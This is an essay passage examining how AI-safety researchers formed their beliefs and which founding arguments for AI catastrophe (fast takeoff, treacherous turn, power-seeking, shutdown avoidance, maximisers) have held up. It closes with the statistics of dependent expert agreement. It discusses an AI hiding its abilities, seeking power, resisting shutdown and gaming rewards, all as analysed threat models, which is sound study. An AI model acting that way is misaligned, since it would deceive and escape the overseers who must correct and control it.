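Individual stories can show the order in which things happened, which the surveys mostly can't. Of the eight below, seven come from Bergal's hand-picked interviews about careers and one comes from a forum comment. They fall roughly into three types. In some, the founding network's texts converted the person, in others the person was already worried and then found the field, and in the rest the two are mixed together.

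Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, is the clearest case of a researcher persuaded by a book. At school he read LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, but neither made him expect powerful AI soon. He went from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter during a physics doctorate in Queensland, and then read Ord's *The Precipice*. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Ord's book convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk and that he should work on it at once. But he ranks the book second among his influences, behind the university effective altruism group that had introduced him to AI safety.

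The forum commenter also got the belief from reading, but describes something closer to deference. They read Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts in 2014 and 2015 and thought the case about unfriendly AI made sense. In a later comment on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, they say they were "mostly deferring" to Yudkowsky because he seemed so much more intelligent than they were on these subjects. This is the only one of the eight accounts that is mainly about belief, and the only one in which the person openly admits to borrowing it.

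Max Nadeau and Adam Kaufman were worried before they met anyone in the field. Nadeau told Bergal he had only a vague sense that he might want to do something until he met people at Harvard who had "a whole way of thinking about it". Kaufman had known from an early age that a superintelligence would be frightening, but assumed nobody would build one in his lifetime. He then joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety society, where he made most of his close friends.

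Both men were already worried, but this doesn't show that their original worry was independent of the founders. Nadeau was a student in 2022, so he was probably at school in the years after *Superintelligence* came out, when dangerous machines were a common subject in newspapers, blogs and films. Neither man says where he first got the idea, and he may not know. The community then gave them a vocabulary, a set of standard arguments and a list of problems to work on, and in this way even a vague fear that someone reached alone can become a detailed view that the rest of the community shares.

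Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to go into finance and considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague". A careers call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to find out more before making up his mind, and put him in touch with people doing the work. He nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on internships at FHI, DeepMind and Russell's centre at Berkeley. He left with a much stronger sense that something important was happening and that he could help. His case is mixed, because a founder's fiction led him to the community, but it took years of contact with other people to bring him into the field.

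Marius Hobbhahn and Gabriel Wu are also mixed cases. Both received a book from FHI as new students, but both give more credit to people than to the book. Wu joined seven to ten students who met every week in a Harvard dining hall to discuss existential risk. He says he was helped most by members noticing him, believing in him and repeatedly reminding him to apply for things.

Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants for AI governance at Coefficient Giving, fits none of the three types well. Brewer found 80,000 Hours by searching the internet for careers advice before university, and then read *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism. Brewer became interested in AI safety later, through arguing about it with friends in the Oxford group. "Mixed" is the nearest label. Friends did the persuading, but arguing with them gave Brewer a chance to find flaws in the case.

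Of the eight people, two were converted by texts, two were already worried and four were mixed cases. Five of them read or received something by Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Ord early on. The proportion means little in a sample this small and hand-picked, but the way people described those texts helps explain the 2023 survey. Neither Hobbhahn nor Wu listed the book among the things that mattered most. If they had answered the survey the same way, neither would have credited Bostrom or Ord.

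Reading the founders can also lead people into work other than safety. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the literature warning of AI doom inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. This is a journalist's judgement, not Altman's own account, so it does not belong with the eight. If the journalist is right, at least one reader took the argument that superintelligence would be enormously powerful as a reason to help build it.

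### Can people remember what persuaded them?

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey happened to test how stable such answers are, because it asked about influences both with and without a list. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents chose from a list of 34 names, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Open Philanthropy reports that, in a sample of 50 people examined by hand, about one in five had named an organisation, text or group among their top factors and then put a different one ahead of it when choosing from the list. A list can remind people of influences they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to name an organisation they happen to like.

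People probably remember some kinds of influence more easily than others. A workshop in California happened on a particular date, with particular people, and may have led to a job offer. An argument that someone absorbed from dozens of blog posts over several years is harder to name as one of four big influences, which would lead the surveys to understate the effect of reading. The surveys could also overstate it, because people who have joined a community learn which books its members admire, and may give a famous book a bigger part in their story than it had at the time.

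One reader of the 2022 survey suggested asking people in what year they came to believe that AI was a severe risk, and the organisers agreed that this would have been interesting to ask. A researcher could compare that year with the year each person encountered each book, group and job, and at least rule out influences that came after the belief.

### Would they have worried anyway?

Several of the people Bergal spoke to guessed what would have happened without the friends, funding or groups that helped them into AI safety. Brewer guessed that having friends who already took AI safety seriously had saved about six months. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, expected to have reached the field eventually without an initial grant and fellowship, but much more slowly. Kaufman thought he probably needed to be among intelligent people planning careers in AI safety to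 consider one seriously himself. He imagined that without the Harvard club he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do, but he doesn't say he would have been less afraid of AI.

Kaufman's answer suggests the groups may have changed what people did more than what they believed. If so, the high scores for programmes in the 2023 survey are mostly evidence about recruitment, and people's fear of AI may have come from earlier reading, watching AI improve or something else.

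People who say "I would have got there anyway" may also be imagining another route through the same network. If nobody had handed Hobbhahn *Superintelligence*, he might have read *The Precipice* a few years later, or met someone who had. When Open Philanthropy sorted people's first encounters, it treated a book as irreplaceable but a friend who merely recommended it as replaceable, because almost anyone could have done that. The same reasoning applies to the books, since one FHI book could often have replaced another. Each may therefore have made little difference to a given reader, while FHI as a whole made a large one.

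Independence depends on whether the person would have become worried about AI if neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had written about it. Even an honest and accurate memory cannot settle this, because nobody has lived in that world. The founders may also have changed the technology itself, which makes the question harder. Some commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew partly out of efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk. Another replied that, without those efforts, the world would face the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare. If the first commenters are even partly right, Kaufman might have seen weaker language models in a world without the founders, and had less reason to think the problem urgent.

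The accounts are also becoming dated. Most of the influences in the 2020 survey took effect between 2015 and 2018, and those in the 2023 survey mainly between 2020 and 2022. Bergal thinks people now more often come across AI safety without going through effective altruism first. Someone who became worried in 2025 could have started with a chatbot, a newspaper or *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about runaway AI progress. Some of this newer material still comes from the founding network, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote. But a survey of people who joined before ChatGPT cannot show how much of the newcomers' concern comes from that network.

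## Which founding assumptions have later researchers kept, changed or dropped?

In 2018 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, told an effective altruism conference in London that the published case for an AI catastrophe was weaker than it might look. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, found few sources for it beyond *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays and a few shorter pieces, most of which came out before deep learning transformed AI. Over the next few years, several other people from the same circles examined the founding premises and dropped some of them. Most of these critics still thought AI risk deserved serious work, but their reasons were no longer quite the ones Yudkowsky and Bostrom had given.

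| Founding premise | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Kept, but it does less of the work |
| Instrumental convergence | Kept in a modest form; the form that implies catastrophe is in dispute |
| AI as an explicit goal-maximiser | Mostly dropped |
| Human values are hard to teach | Changed: describing them was easier than expected, but getting a system to act on them may not be |
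| Fast takeoff | Changed, usually from days or weeks to months or years |
| Treacherous turn | Kept, though many expect weaker systems to try it first and get caught |
| One decisive winner | No longer essential; many worry about AI systems as a group |
| A small team builds a provably safe AI | Dropped, even at MIRI |

### Does a dangerous AI have to be a maximiser?

The orthogonality thesis has lasted best, partly because it claims only that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The internal critics have mostly left it alone. But in the paperclip story, someone builds a very capable machine and then gives it a goal. Garfinkel pointed out that machine learning tends to work the other way round, with developers rewarding or correcting a system's behaviour while it is still becoming capable. Researchers now argue about which goals training tends to produce, and the orthogonality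 thesis can't settle that question.

The assumption that AI will be a utility maximiser has held up less well. A utility maximiser always takes whichever action scores highest on one fixed measure. It would have a use for every resource in the universe, which would make even a harmless-sounding goal deadly. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that exact maximisation takes far too much computation for any real machine, so every real system falls short of it. She describes a spectrum that runs from an ordinary thermostat, through one that also works the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees.

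Useful machines may be very unlike maximisers. Grace imagines a robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", which together keep a house tidy. It would not look for strange new ways to tidy the house or try to make itself more consistent. Companies also have a commercial reason not to build maximisers if these tend to do damage, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff with surprising plans for the firm.

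Defenders of the older picture have relied on coherence arguments, according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences loses out by its own standards and so has a reason to turn itself into a maximiser. Grace doubts that an agent's attempts to repair its preferences would always work. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it sets the two equal, but its preferences are still circular. In the comments on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo had already included significant criticism of coherence arguments in a list of the field's recent changes of mind.

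Grace suggested that, if she was right, demand might be mostly for systems that turn an input into an output, like the image generator DALL-E. AI companies now sell agents that work alone for hours, which is partial evidence against her view. But these agents pursue tasks, and a system can persist at a task without trying to control everything that might affect it.

### Do language models show that human values are easy to teach?

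Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile because leaving out one part of it, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to a child drawing a face from memory and leaving out the nose. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom in the same way, but a system that learns from large amounts of data makes a different kind of mistake. Grace looked at eight computer-generated faces, without cherry-picking, and they all had noses. She writes that if AI learns her values as well as it has learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

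One weakness of the comparison is that a face generator produces typical faces and doesn't search every possible image for the one that scores highest as a face. A system that searches that hard will tend to find the places where the score is wrong. Paul Christiano rejects much of Yudkowsky's case but agrees with him here. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he doubts that any reward function usable in training would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to optimise as hard as possible. Small errors about values therefore matter much more if the system is close to being a maximiser, and anyone who drops that premise has less reason to fear them.

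GPT-4 shifted the debate to what MIRI had predicted. In an old example of Yudkowsky's, a person wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Matthew Barnett thought GPT-4 plainly understood requests better than the genie did. His *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) distinguishes between understanding human values, stating them reliably to anyone who asks, and caring about them. He claims that MIRI expected stating them reliably to be hard and that GPT-4 could already do it fairly well, but he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

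MIRI replies that the main problem was always getting an AI to care about what people want. Nate Soares, its president, has said that alignment is mostly about "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and much less about choosing what to point it at. MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports him, since MIRI warned there that a system able to work out its operators' goals would still need its builders to make it pursue them.

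But the same agenda called writing out those goals for a machine "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. In a talk that Barnett quotes, also from 2017, Soares described the broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after being told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early. One of the two problems MIRI expected to be hard has turned out to be much easier. Yudkowsky's example of a programmer who wrote down ten parts of human value and missed 235 is no longer a good model of how an AI learns what people want.

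The other problem is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what a system ends up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, yet their descendants enjoy sweeteners with no calories. Christiano had already called natural selection a weak analogy because people can steer training on purpose, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably turn out that way, at least within the present range of human ability, but he expects that the method could still fail far beyond that range.

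Neither analogy shows how hard the problem is. Christiano thinks that nobody really knows yet, because people have done so little work on it, and that the problem may well be very hard.

### How fast, and how many winners?

Much of *Superintelligence* depends on the assumption that one system's abilities will jump suddenly. Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which he wrote at FHI with many ideas from Garfinkel, traces three of Bostrom's claims back to it. A single AI could gain a decisive advantage only if it got far ahead of every other AI. Developers would lose the chance to learn by trial and error only if dangerous ability arrived all at once. Without a jump, weaker systems would presumably attempt a treacherous turn first and fail.

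Christiano and Grace proposed a version without the jump, in which companies spread misaligned AI systems through the economy and human values gradually stop shaping the future. This version only requires AI systems as a group to be far ahead of people, while Bostrom's required one AI to be far ahead of the next best. The obvious objection is that people would notice and fix the trouble while the systems were still weak. One reader of Adamczewski's post answered that a flaw can be easy to see but hard to repair, and that a flawed system may work well enough for people to keep using it. That is plausible, but the danger then depends on how companies and governments respond to years of warnings, which is much harder to predict from general facts about intelligence.

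Christiano thinks gradual progress can still be fast. He expects AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable in years, with a real chance of months, and he thinks a catastrophe could look like an abrupt coup. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about the path. He expects AI systems to get steadily better at improving AI, with no special point at which one becomes able to improve itself. He also expects that by the time any system can build nanotechnology, others will already have transformed research or killed people in what he calls more boring ways. He doubts that an AI would hide its abilities while waiting for a chance to cause trouble, because training rewards impressive results and so weeds out systems that hold back. He also thinks researchers can study in advance how an AI might behave well in order to deceive them.

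Some researchers outside MIRI still expect a fast takeoff. Of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, four thought a "hard" takeoff (a leap to superintelligence within months, days or hours) was likely, and one thought it unlikely. The other 12 may not have discussed it. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the change from ordinary life to out-of-control superhuman systems would take less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected it to take several months to a couple of years.

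The idea of one decisive winner also shaped plans for preventing disaster. Yudkowsky has discussed a "pivotal act", in which a laboratory uses an aligned AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, for example by restricting powerful computers everywhere. Christiano considers this misguided because a laboratory with that much power could dictate anything else it liked, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He would rather use aligned AI to speed up safety research and demonstrate the danger convincingly. On this point he is closer to Hanson, who expected many firms and countries to share the gains, than to Yudkowsky.

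Almost nobody still expects a small, careful team to build a provably safe superintelligence. Christiano says Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that real AI would come from a small group rather than a large industry. MIRI looked for a precise formula for corrigibility and didn't find one, and by 2024 it had made research a lower priority than its campaign to halt AI development. Giving up on the small team should make someone who accepts the other premises more worried, because that team was part of the plan for preventing disaster.

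### How much power would an AI seek?

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy made the case for existential risk from AI without the earlier assumptions of a sudden jump in capabilities and a single winner. Its first premises are that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The remaining premises are that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that their power will grow until humanity has lost all control, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith later put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10%.

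This version depends heavily on instrumental convergence, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's modest thesis is too weak to support it. David Thorstad, a philosopher, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Goal realisation: some means, such as power, would help an agent achieve many different goals.
2. Goal pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
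3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: many would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world. So even if power would be useful to an AI, it doesn't follow that the AI would accept the ruin of humanity to get it.

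Thorstad disputes the usual answer, that a misaligned AI would not share our scruples, on the grounds that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care very little about disempowering people, or want something else so much that it outweighed everything. Training has produced odd failures in very simple systems. One program, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to collect keys for their own sake when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad doubts that such failures would grow large enough to cause a catastrophe in systems with a good grasp of morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give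 everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is weak evidence. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and a model's answer about what it would do may not match its behaviour. An AI with bad goals that wanted people's trust would also have answered no.

Thorstad also takes on a mathematical argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain kind of model, situations that leave an agent more options tend to give it more power. They defined the power of a situation s as

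Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward it gets for being in s now, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values future reward compared with present reward. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. Power in this sense is roughly how well the agent could do, on average, if we did not know its goal.

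A small example shows why this seems relevant to switching an AI off. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up. It can shut down for good, or enter a room and settle in either of two places. These three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, and shutdown comes first in only two, so four of the six possible agents avoid it. If the room has 99 places, 99% of possible agents avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

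Thorstad answers by imagining that the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a set of 100 connected states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If the alternative is a room with two places, the best of the 102 outcomes is in Dreamland in about 98% of rankings. The same counting argument that implied resistance to shutdown therefore implies that most agents will willingly lock themselves in Dreamland. Either that is right and the problem has an easy solution, or it is absurd, because any intelligent agent would see that the 100 states are much the same, and counting states was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

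I.J. Good's and Bostrom's successors should accept the second answer, and it does real damage to the theorem as evidence about actual AI.

But it doesn't affect Bostrom's original reasoning, because he did not count states. An agent that wants something done in the outside world can't get it done while switched off or in Dreamland, so it has a reason to avoid both.

Thorstad also objects that training does not pick goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person more likely to harm her. Similarly, we can't infer much from the number of possible power-seeking goals about how often training produces one. This seems right, and it makes experiments on training much more important than general theorems.

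His third claim may require too much, because it concerns what a wide range of agents would be likely to do, while Carlsmith needs only some misaligned systems to seek power. Suppose each of 100 separately built systems had a 1% chance of seeking power on a catastrophic scale. Such behaviour would be very unusual, yet the chance that at least one system showed it would be about 63%, if the chances were independent. Whether one such system would be enough to cause a catastrophe depends on whether the other 99 could stop it, so this reply returns to the old question of whether a single system could win decisively.

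### A conclusion that outlived its premises

Garfinkel worried about what he called "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays the same while its reasons change. He compared it to a car's check-engine light, a warning that people may have held the conclusion first and looked for arguments afterwards. Ngo had the same worry in 2019, after people at a conference gave him at least six different reasons for working on AI safety.

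Researchers can also have an innocent reason for keeping a conclusion after dropping one argument for it, because other arguments may still support it. Ngo, crediting Beth Barnes, asks readers to imagine a campaign against nuclear weapons in the 1930s, before anyone had built one. Its members could have had at least four different reasons for concern, and they would have been right to worry even though some of those reasons would look silly now.

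How well a conclusion survives the loss of one support depends on whether its supports are separate. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is about 27%, and discarding one lowers it only to 19%. A single argument that needs three premises, each 50% likely, has a 12.5% chance of being sound, and cutting one premise to 10% lowers that to 2.5%. The case in *Superintelligence* was mostly of the second kind. Ngo's list has fewer separate supports than it suggested. He at first thought his six arguments were distinct, but he later decided that three of them and part of another were facets of one argument, about people losing control to a more intelligent "second species".

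If the newer arguments existed before the old premises ran into trouble, people are less likely to have invented them to save the conclusion. A commenter who had been involved from the early days told Ngo that many of them did. The commenter said that some early supporters had also feared competition between several AIs, and that coherent extrapolated volition was an attempt to deal with flaws in people themselves. But Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the ones they replaced, as we would expect if they were hurried repairs.

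In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Garfinkel wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. He did not think new evidence could explain the whole shift in the community's views, because the influential case against a fast takeoff could have been written in the mid-2000s, and Hanson and Grace had published good critiques more than a decade before. He suspected that people in the community had deferred too much.

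Another test is whether people became less confident when they gave up a premise, and many seem to have. Garfinkel remembered the mood becoming less gloomy between 2017 and 2020. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk at around 10% and agreed that this was lower than the figure many worried people would give. MIRI is harder to defend on this test. It was wrong about how soon AI would master language, yet its leaders still gave their book a title as confident as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They can say that the premises they gave up were not the important ones, and that the loss of the careful small team made things worse. But they would have a stronger case if they had said beforehand which discoveries would make them less worried.

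We can learn much less from the priority researchers give to AI risk, because it hardly depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone can lose most of their confidence in the argument and still have honest reasons to keep the same job. Christiano reckoned that good preparation might cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and that one extra person might achieve a thousandth of that, or a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the risk were a tenth as large, the chance would be 1 in 200,000, which many people would still think worth a career. Garfinkel also continued to treat the subject as a high priority. In 2018 he had argued that working on it was a good bet even if the case was unproven, because so few people were doing so.

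It also matters whether individuals changed their minds or new people arrived. One commenter told Garfinkel that most people with a considered view in 2017 still held it three years later, and that younger researchers who sided with Christiano had shifted the balance. Rohin Shah, one of those younger researchers, said his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. If newcomers joined because of the old arguments and later rejected them, they may have stayed because of better arguments, or because of friends and salaries. Those who rejected the arguments and left are missing from all these discussions. To tell the two readings apart, someone would have to find people who read *Superintelligence* when it came out, including those who now do something else, record which premises each of them later gave up, and count how many also gave up the conclusion.

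## Does checking an inherited argument for oneself make agreement independent?

Ben Garfinkel, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano worked through the founding network's case for AI risk and rejected parts of it. Other researchers have worked through the same case and accepted nearly all of it. Re-derivation means working through an inherited argument step by step and accepting it on one's own judgement. In the first section's example, five independent endorsements raised the chance that an argument was sound from 10% to 78%, while one endorsement and four copies of it raised the chance only to 18%. Five re-derived endorsements would raise the chance to somewhere between those two figures, depending on which mistakes the people checking were able to catch.

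### Followers and checkers

In his article *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that counting the experts on each side of a disagreement can mislead a novice who is trying to choose between them. He gave the example of a guru with slavish followers, who believe whatever he believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who already knows his opinion learns nothing from theirs.

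Goldman proved this with likelihood ratios. Let G stand for the guru believing a claim and F for a follower believing it, and read the vertical bar as "given". The ratio for the two beliefs together is

(P(G | true) / P(G | false)) × (P(F | G, true) / P(F | G, false))

As with the four copied endorsements, a blind follower makes the second fraction 1 and adds no weight. The fraction is also 1 for a follower who sometimes disagrees with the guru, but who agrees 80% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong. To add weight, a follower has to be more likely to agree when the guru is right than when he is wrong. Goldman thought that people can meet this condition even if they learned the view from the guru. For example, a follower might listen to the guru's reasons, think of objections the guru never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them.

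Thomas Kelly made a similar argument in 2010, writing that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He pointed out that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high in past decades. By the same reasoning, doubling a training programme's intake does not strengthen the case for AI risk.

Coady thinks Goldman's principle is false as a general rule. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language overview of the debate, illustrates his objection with a weather forecast. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be bad forecasters but good judges of forecasters. If sensible people who know her record rely on her, a stranger has more reason to trust her. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. She distinguished people who parrot a source from people who assess its reliability,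 watch for contrary evidence and compare what they hear with what they already believe. In her view, the second group's agreement can add weight even when their belief rests entirely on the source.

Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) defends the older view against Lackey. In its main example, Chad copies Beth's answer on a logic exam. If Chad first checks that Beth is good at logic, his assessment of her is a reason to trust her answer, but his copied answer adds nothing to it. Anyone who knew of his assessment would have had just as much reason to trust Beth if he had missed the exam. Coady's weather-watchers fit this description. A student who adopts Christiano's view of AI risk because Christiano seems careful provides a little evidence that Christiano is careful, but none about AI.

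Checking the answer itself is different. In one of Barnett's versions, Chad has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake in Beth's work. Suppose Beth answers twelve yes-or-no questions and gets ten right. Chad catches one of her two mistakes on average. If he never changes a correct answer, they then agree on eleven answers, of which ten are right.

| What Chad does | Chance that an answer they agree on is right |
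|---|---|
| Copies Beth blindly | 83% |
| Copies, but catches half her mistakes | 91% |
| Works alone and is as good as Beth | 96% |

So a second person who checks the first one's work can provide more than half the benefit of a second person who starts from scratch. This is good news for researchers who learned about AI risk from *Superintelligence* and then examined it carefully. But the benefit depends on which half of the mistakes Chad catches. If he and Beth had the same teacher, he may catch her own mistakes but miss all of the teacher's, and a third student from the same class will probably miss them too.

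### Many people, one method

Barnett counts opinions as dependent if an outsider could have predicted that they would agree. If one person's answer is certain once we know another's, the two count as one opinion. The test doesn't require either person to have influenced the other, which Barnett illustrates with a deliberately unrealistic example about telling the sex of chickens. Dawn judges by how a chicken moves its head, and millions of other people judge by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the sensible conclusion is that the chances are even, because only two methods were used and they are equally reliable. This would be true even if each of the millions had discovered the strut method alone.

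Researchers sometimes misapply their methods, so a second person using the same method can still catch slips. But thinking for oneself isn't enough to make agreement independent. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes deciding for oneself from bringing different skills and knowledge to a problem, though people often call both independence. He writes that ten identical experts who each decide alone are like one expert who checks the same evidence ten times.

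The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that almost all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford believed in an important distinction between analytic truths (those true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. He could not believe this was an accident. Students at both universities had presumably studied the arguments and could defend their position, but each group had heard one set of reasons from teachers it knew and admired.

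Researchers still have reason to talk to one another, because discussion can improve their opinions even while making those opinions less independent in the statistical sense. In Wright's example, two experts, Iris and Jill, can each rule out only some of the alternatives to a hypothesis. If Jill explains her argument and Iris tests it against what she knows, together they may rule out all of them.

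Wright also found a gap in a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement among more independent experts is more reliable. The proof assumes that closely linked experts are as likely as independent ones to agree on a claim when it is true. In a made-up example with 100 claims, half of them true, an independent pair of experts jointly accepts 25, of which 20 are true. A closely linked pair agrees more often and jointly accepts 40. Under Dellsén's assumption, 20 of those 40 are true, so the linked pair's agreement is right only half the time, compared with 80% for the independent pair. But if the two pairs are instead equally likely to agree on a false claim, 35 of the 40 are true, and the linked pair does better than the independent pair. Links between experts can therefore make their agreement more or less reliable, depending on whether the links spread corrections or errors.

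### A flaw that everyone misses

To see how much shared training matters, suppose each of the five researchers from the first section endorses a sound argument with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.4. One endorsement still doubles the odds that the argument is sound, and five independent endorsements still multiply those odds by 32.

The five researchers may also share a blind spot for flaws that anyone trained in the same framing is likely to miss. If the argument is unsound, there is a 20% chance that its flaw is of this kind. In that case, the researchers find the argument as convincing as a sound one, and each endorses it with probability 0.8. All five still read the argument alone and report their views honestly.

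If the argument is sound, the chance that all five endorse it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328. If it is unsound, they can all endorse it in two ways. Either the flaw is hidden from them, or it is visible and they all happen to miss it:

0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.0655 + 0.0082 = 0.0737

Dividing 0.328 by 0.0737 gives a ratio of about 4.4 instead of 32, so the chance that the argument is sound rises from 10% to only 33%.

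More generally, let s be the probability that a researcher endorses a sound argument, u the probability of endorsing an unsound one whose flaw is visible, b the chance that an unsound argument's flaw is hidden from everyone, and n the number of researchers, all of whom endorse. The ratio is

R = sⁿ / (b·sⁿ + (1 − b)·uⁿ) = 1 / (b + (1 − b)(u/s)ⁿ)

Because u is smaller than s, the term (u/s)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as more researchers endorse the argument. The ratio therefore approaches 1/b, which is 5 here, and no number of endorsements can raise it above that.

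| Endorsements | Chance with no blind spot | Ratio with a 20% blind spot | Chance with a 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 2 | 31% | 2.5 | 22% |
| 5 | 78% | 4.4 | 33% |
| 10 | 99% | 4.98 | 36% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 36% |

Better researchers would approach the cap with fewer endorsements, but they wouldn't raise it. If they endorsed arguments with visible flaws 20% of the time instead of 40%, five endorsements would give a ratio of 4.98. Raising the cap requires a smaller chance of a blind spot. If that chance is 10%, the cap is 10, which would raise an initial probability of 10% to 53%. If it is 1%, the cap is 100, which would raise the same initial probability to 92%.

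The hard limit also depends on hidden flaws being completely undetectable. If each researcher has a slight chance of sensing that something is wrong, and so endorses an argument with a hidden flaw with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, five endorsements give a ratio of 7.8 and further endorsements keep raising it. But a flawed argument can also be more persuasive than a sound one, perhaps because it is simpler or makes a better story. If researchers endorse arguments with hidden flaws 90% of the time, the ratio peaks at 2.7 with four endorsements and then falls. From the fourteenth endorsement on, it is below 1, and unanimity is evidence against the argument, because a sound argument usually fails to persuade a few competent readers.

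Political theorists found the same problem in Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and with enough voters it is almost never wrong. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have argued that this is too optimistic, because voters share evidence, education and other influences that can mislead them together. Suppose these influences help on four questions in five, so that each voter is right 70% of the time, but mislead on the fifth, so that each is right only 20% of the time. The average voter is still right 60% of the time, but the majority of a huge crowd is right on only four questions in five. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the theorem, large groups still do better than small ones but can be wrong.

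Philosophers writing about disagreement have mostly left out such quantities. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* criticizes both sides for not estimating how much harm dependence does, and tries to estimate it using jury theorems. For AI risk, the missing number is b. Nobody has measured it, and the 20% in the example is invented.

### What checking can miss in the case for AI risk

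The record of the founding arguments gives some idea of whether b is large or small. Grace, Christiano and Garfinkel all knew the framing well and still found faults in it, which would not have happened in a community of blind followers. Because they were willing to reject some premises, their acceptance of the others carries some weight.

However, some of the faults took a long time to become widely recognized. Many careful readers still accepted a fast takeoff years after Hanson had published his objections. Readers who met the argument in its original setting seem to have been less likely to act on the flaw, even though it was visible and so not strictly a blind spot.

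Checking an argument for oneself is best at testing the steps from premises to conclusion. Someone can check, for example, that an agent with a goal in the outside world would usually have a reason to avoid being switched off. That step is sound, and a hundred people who check it will probably agree. But a reader who accepts the word "agent" from the argument has already pictured an AI as something with a lasting goal, and can check every later step without asking whether training produces such things. Similarly, readers who accept the word "takeoff" can argue about its speed before asking whether AI progress will have a distinct moment of that kind.

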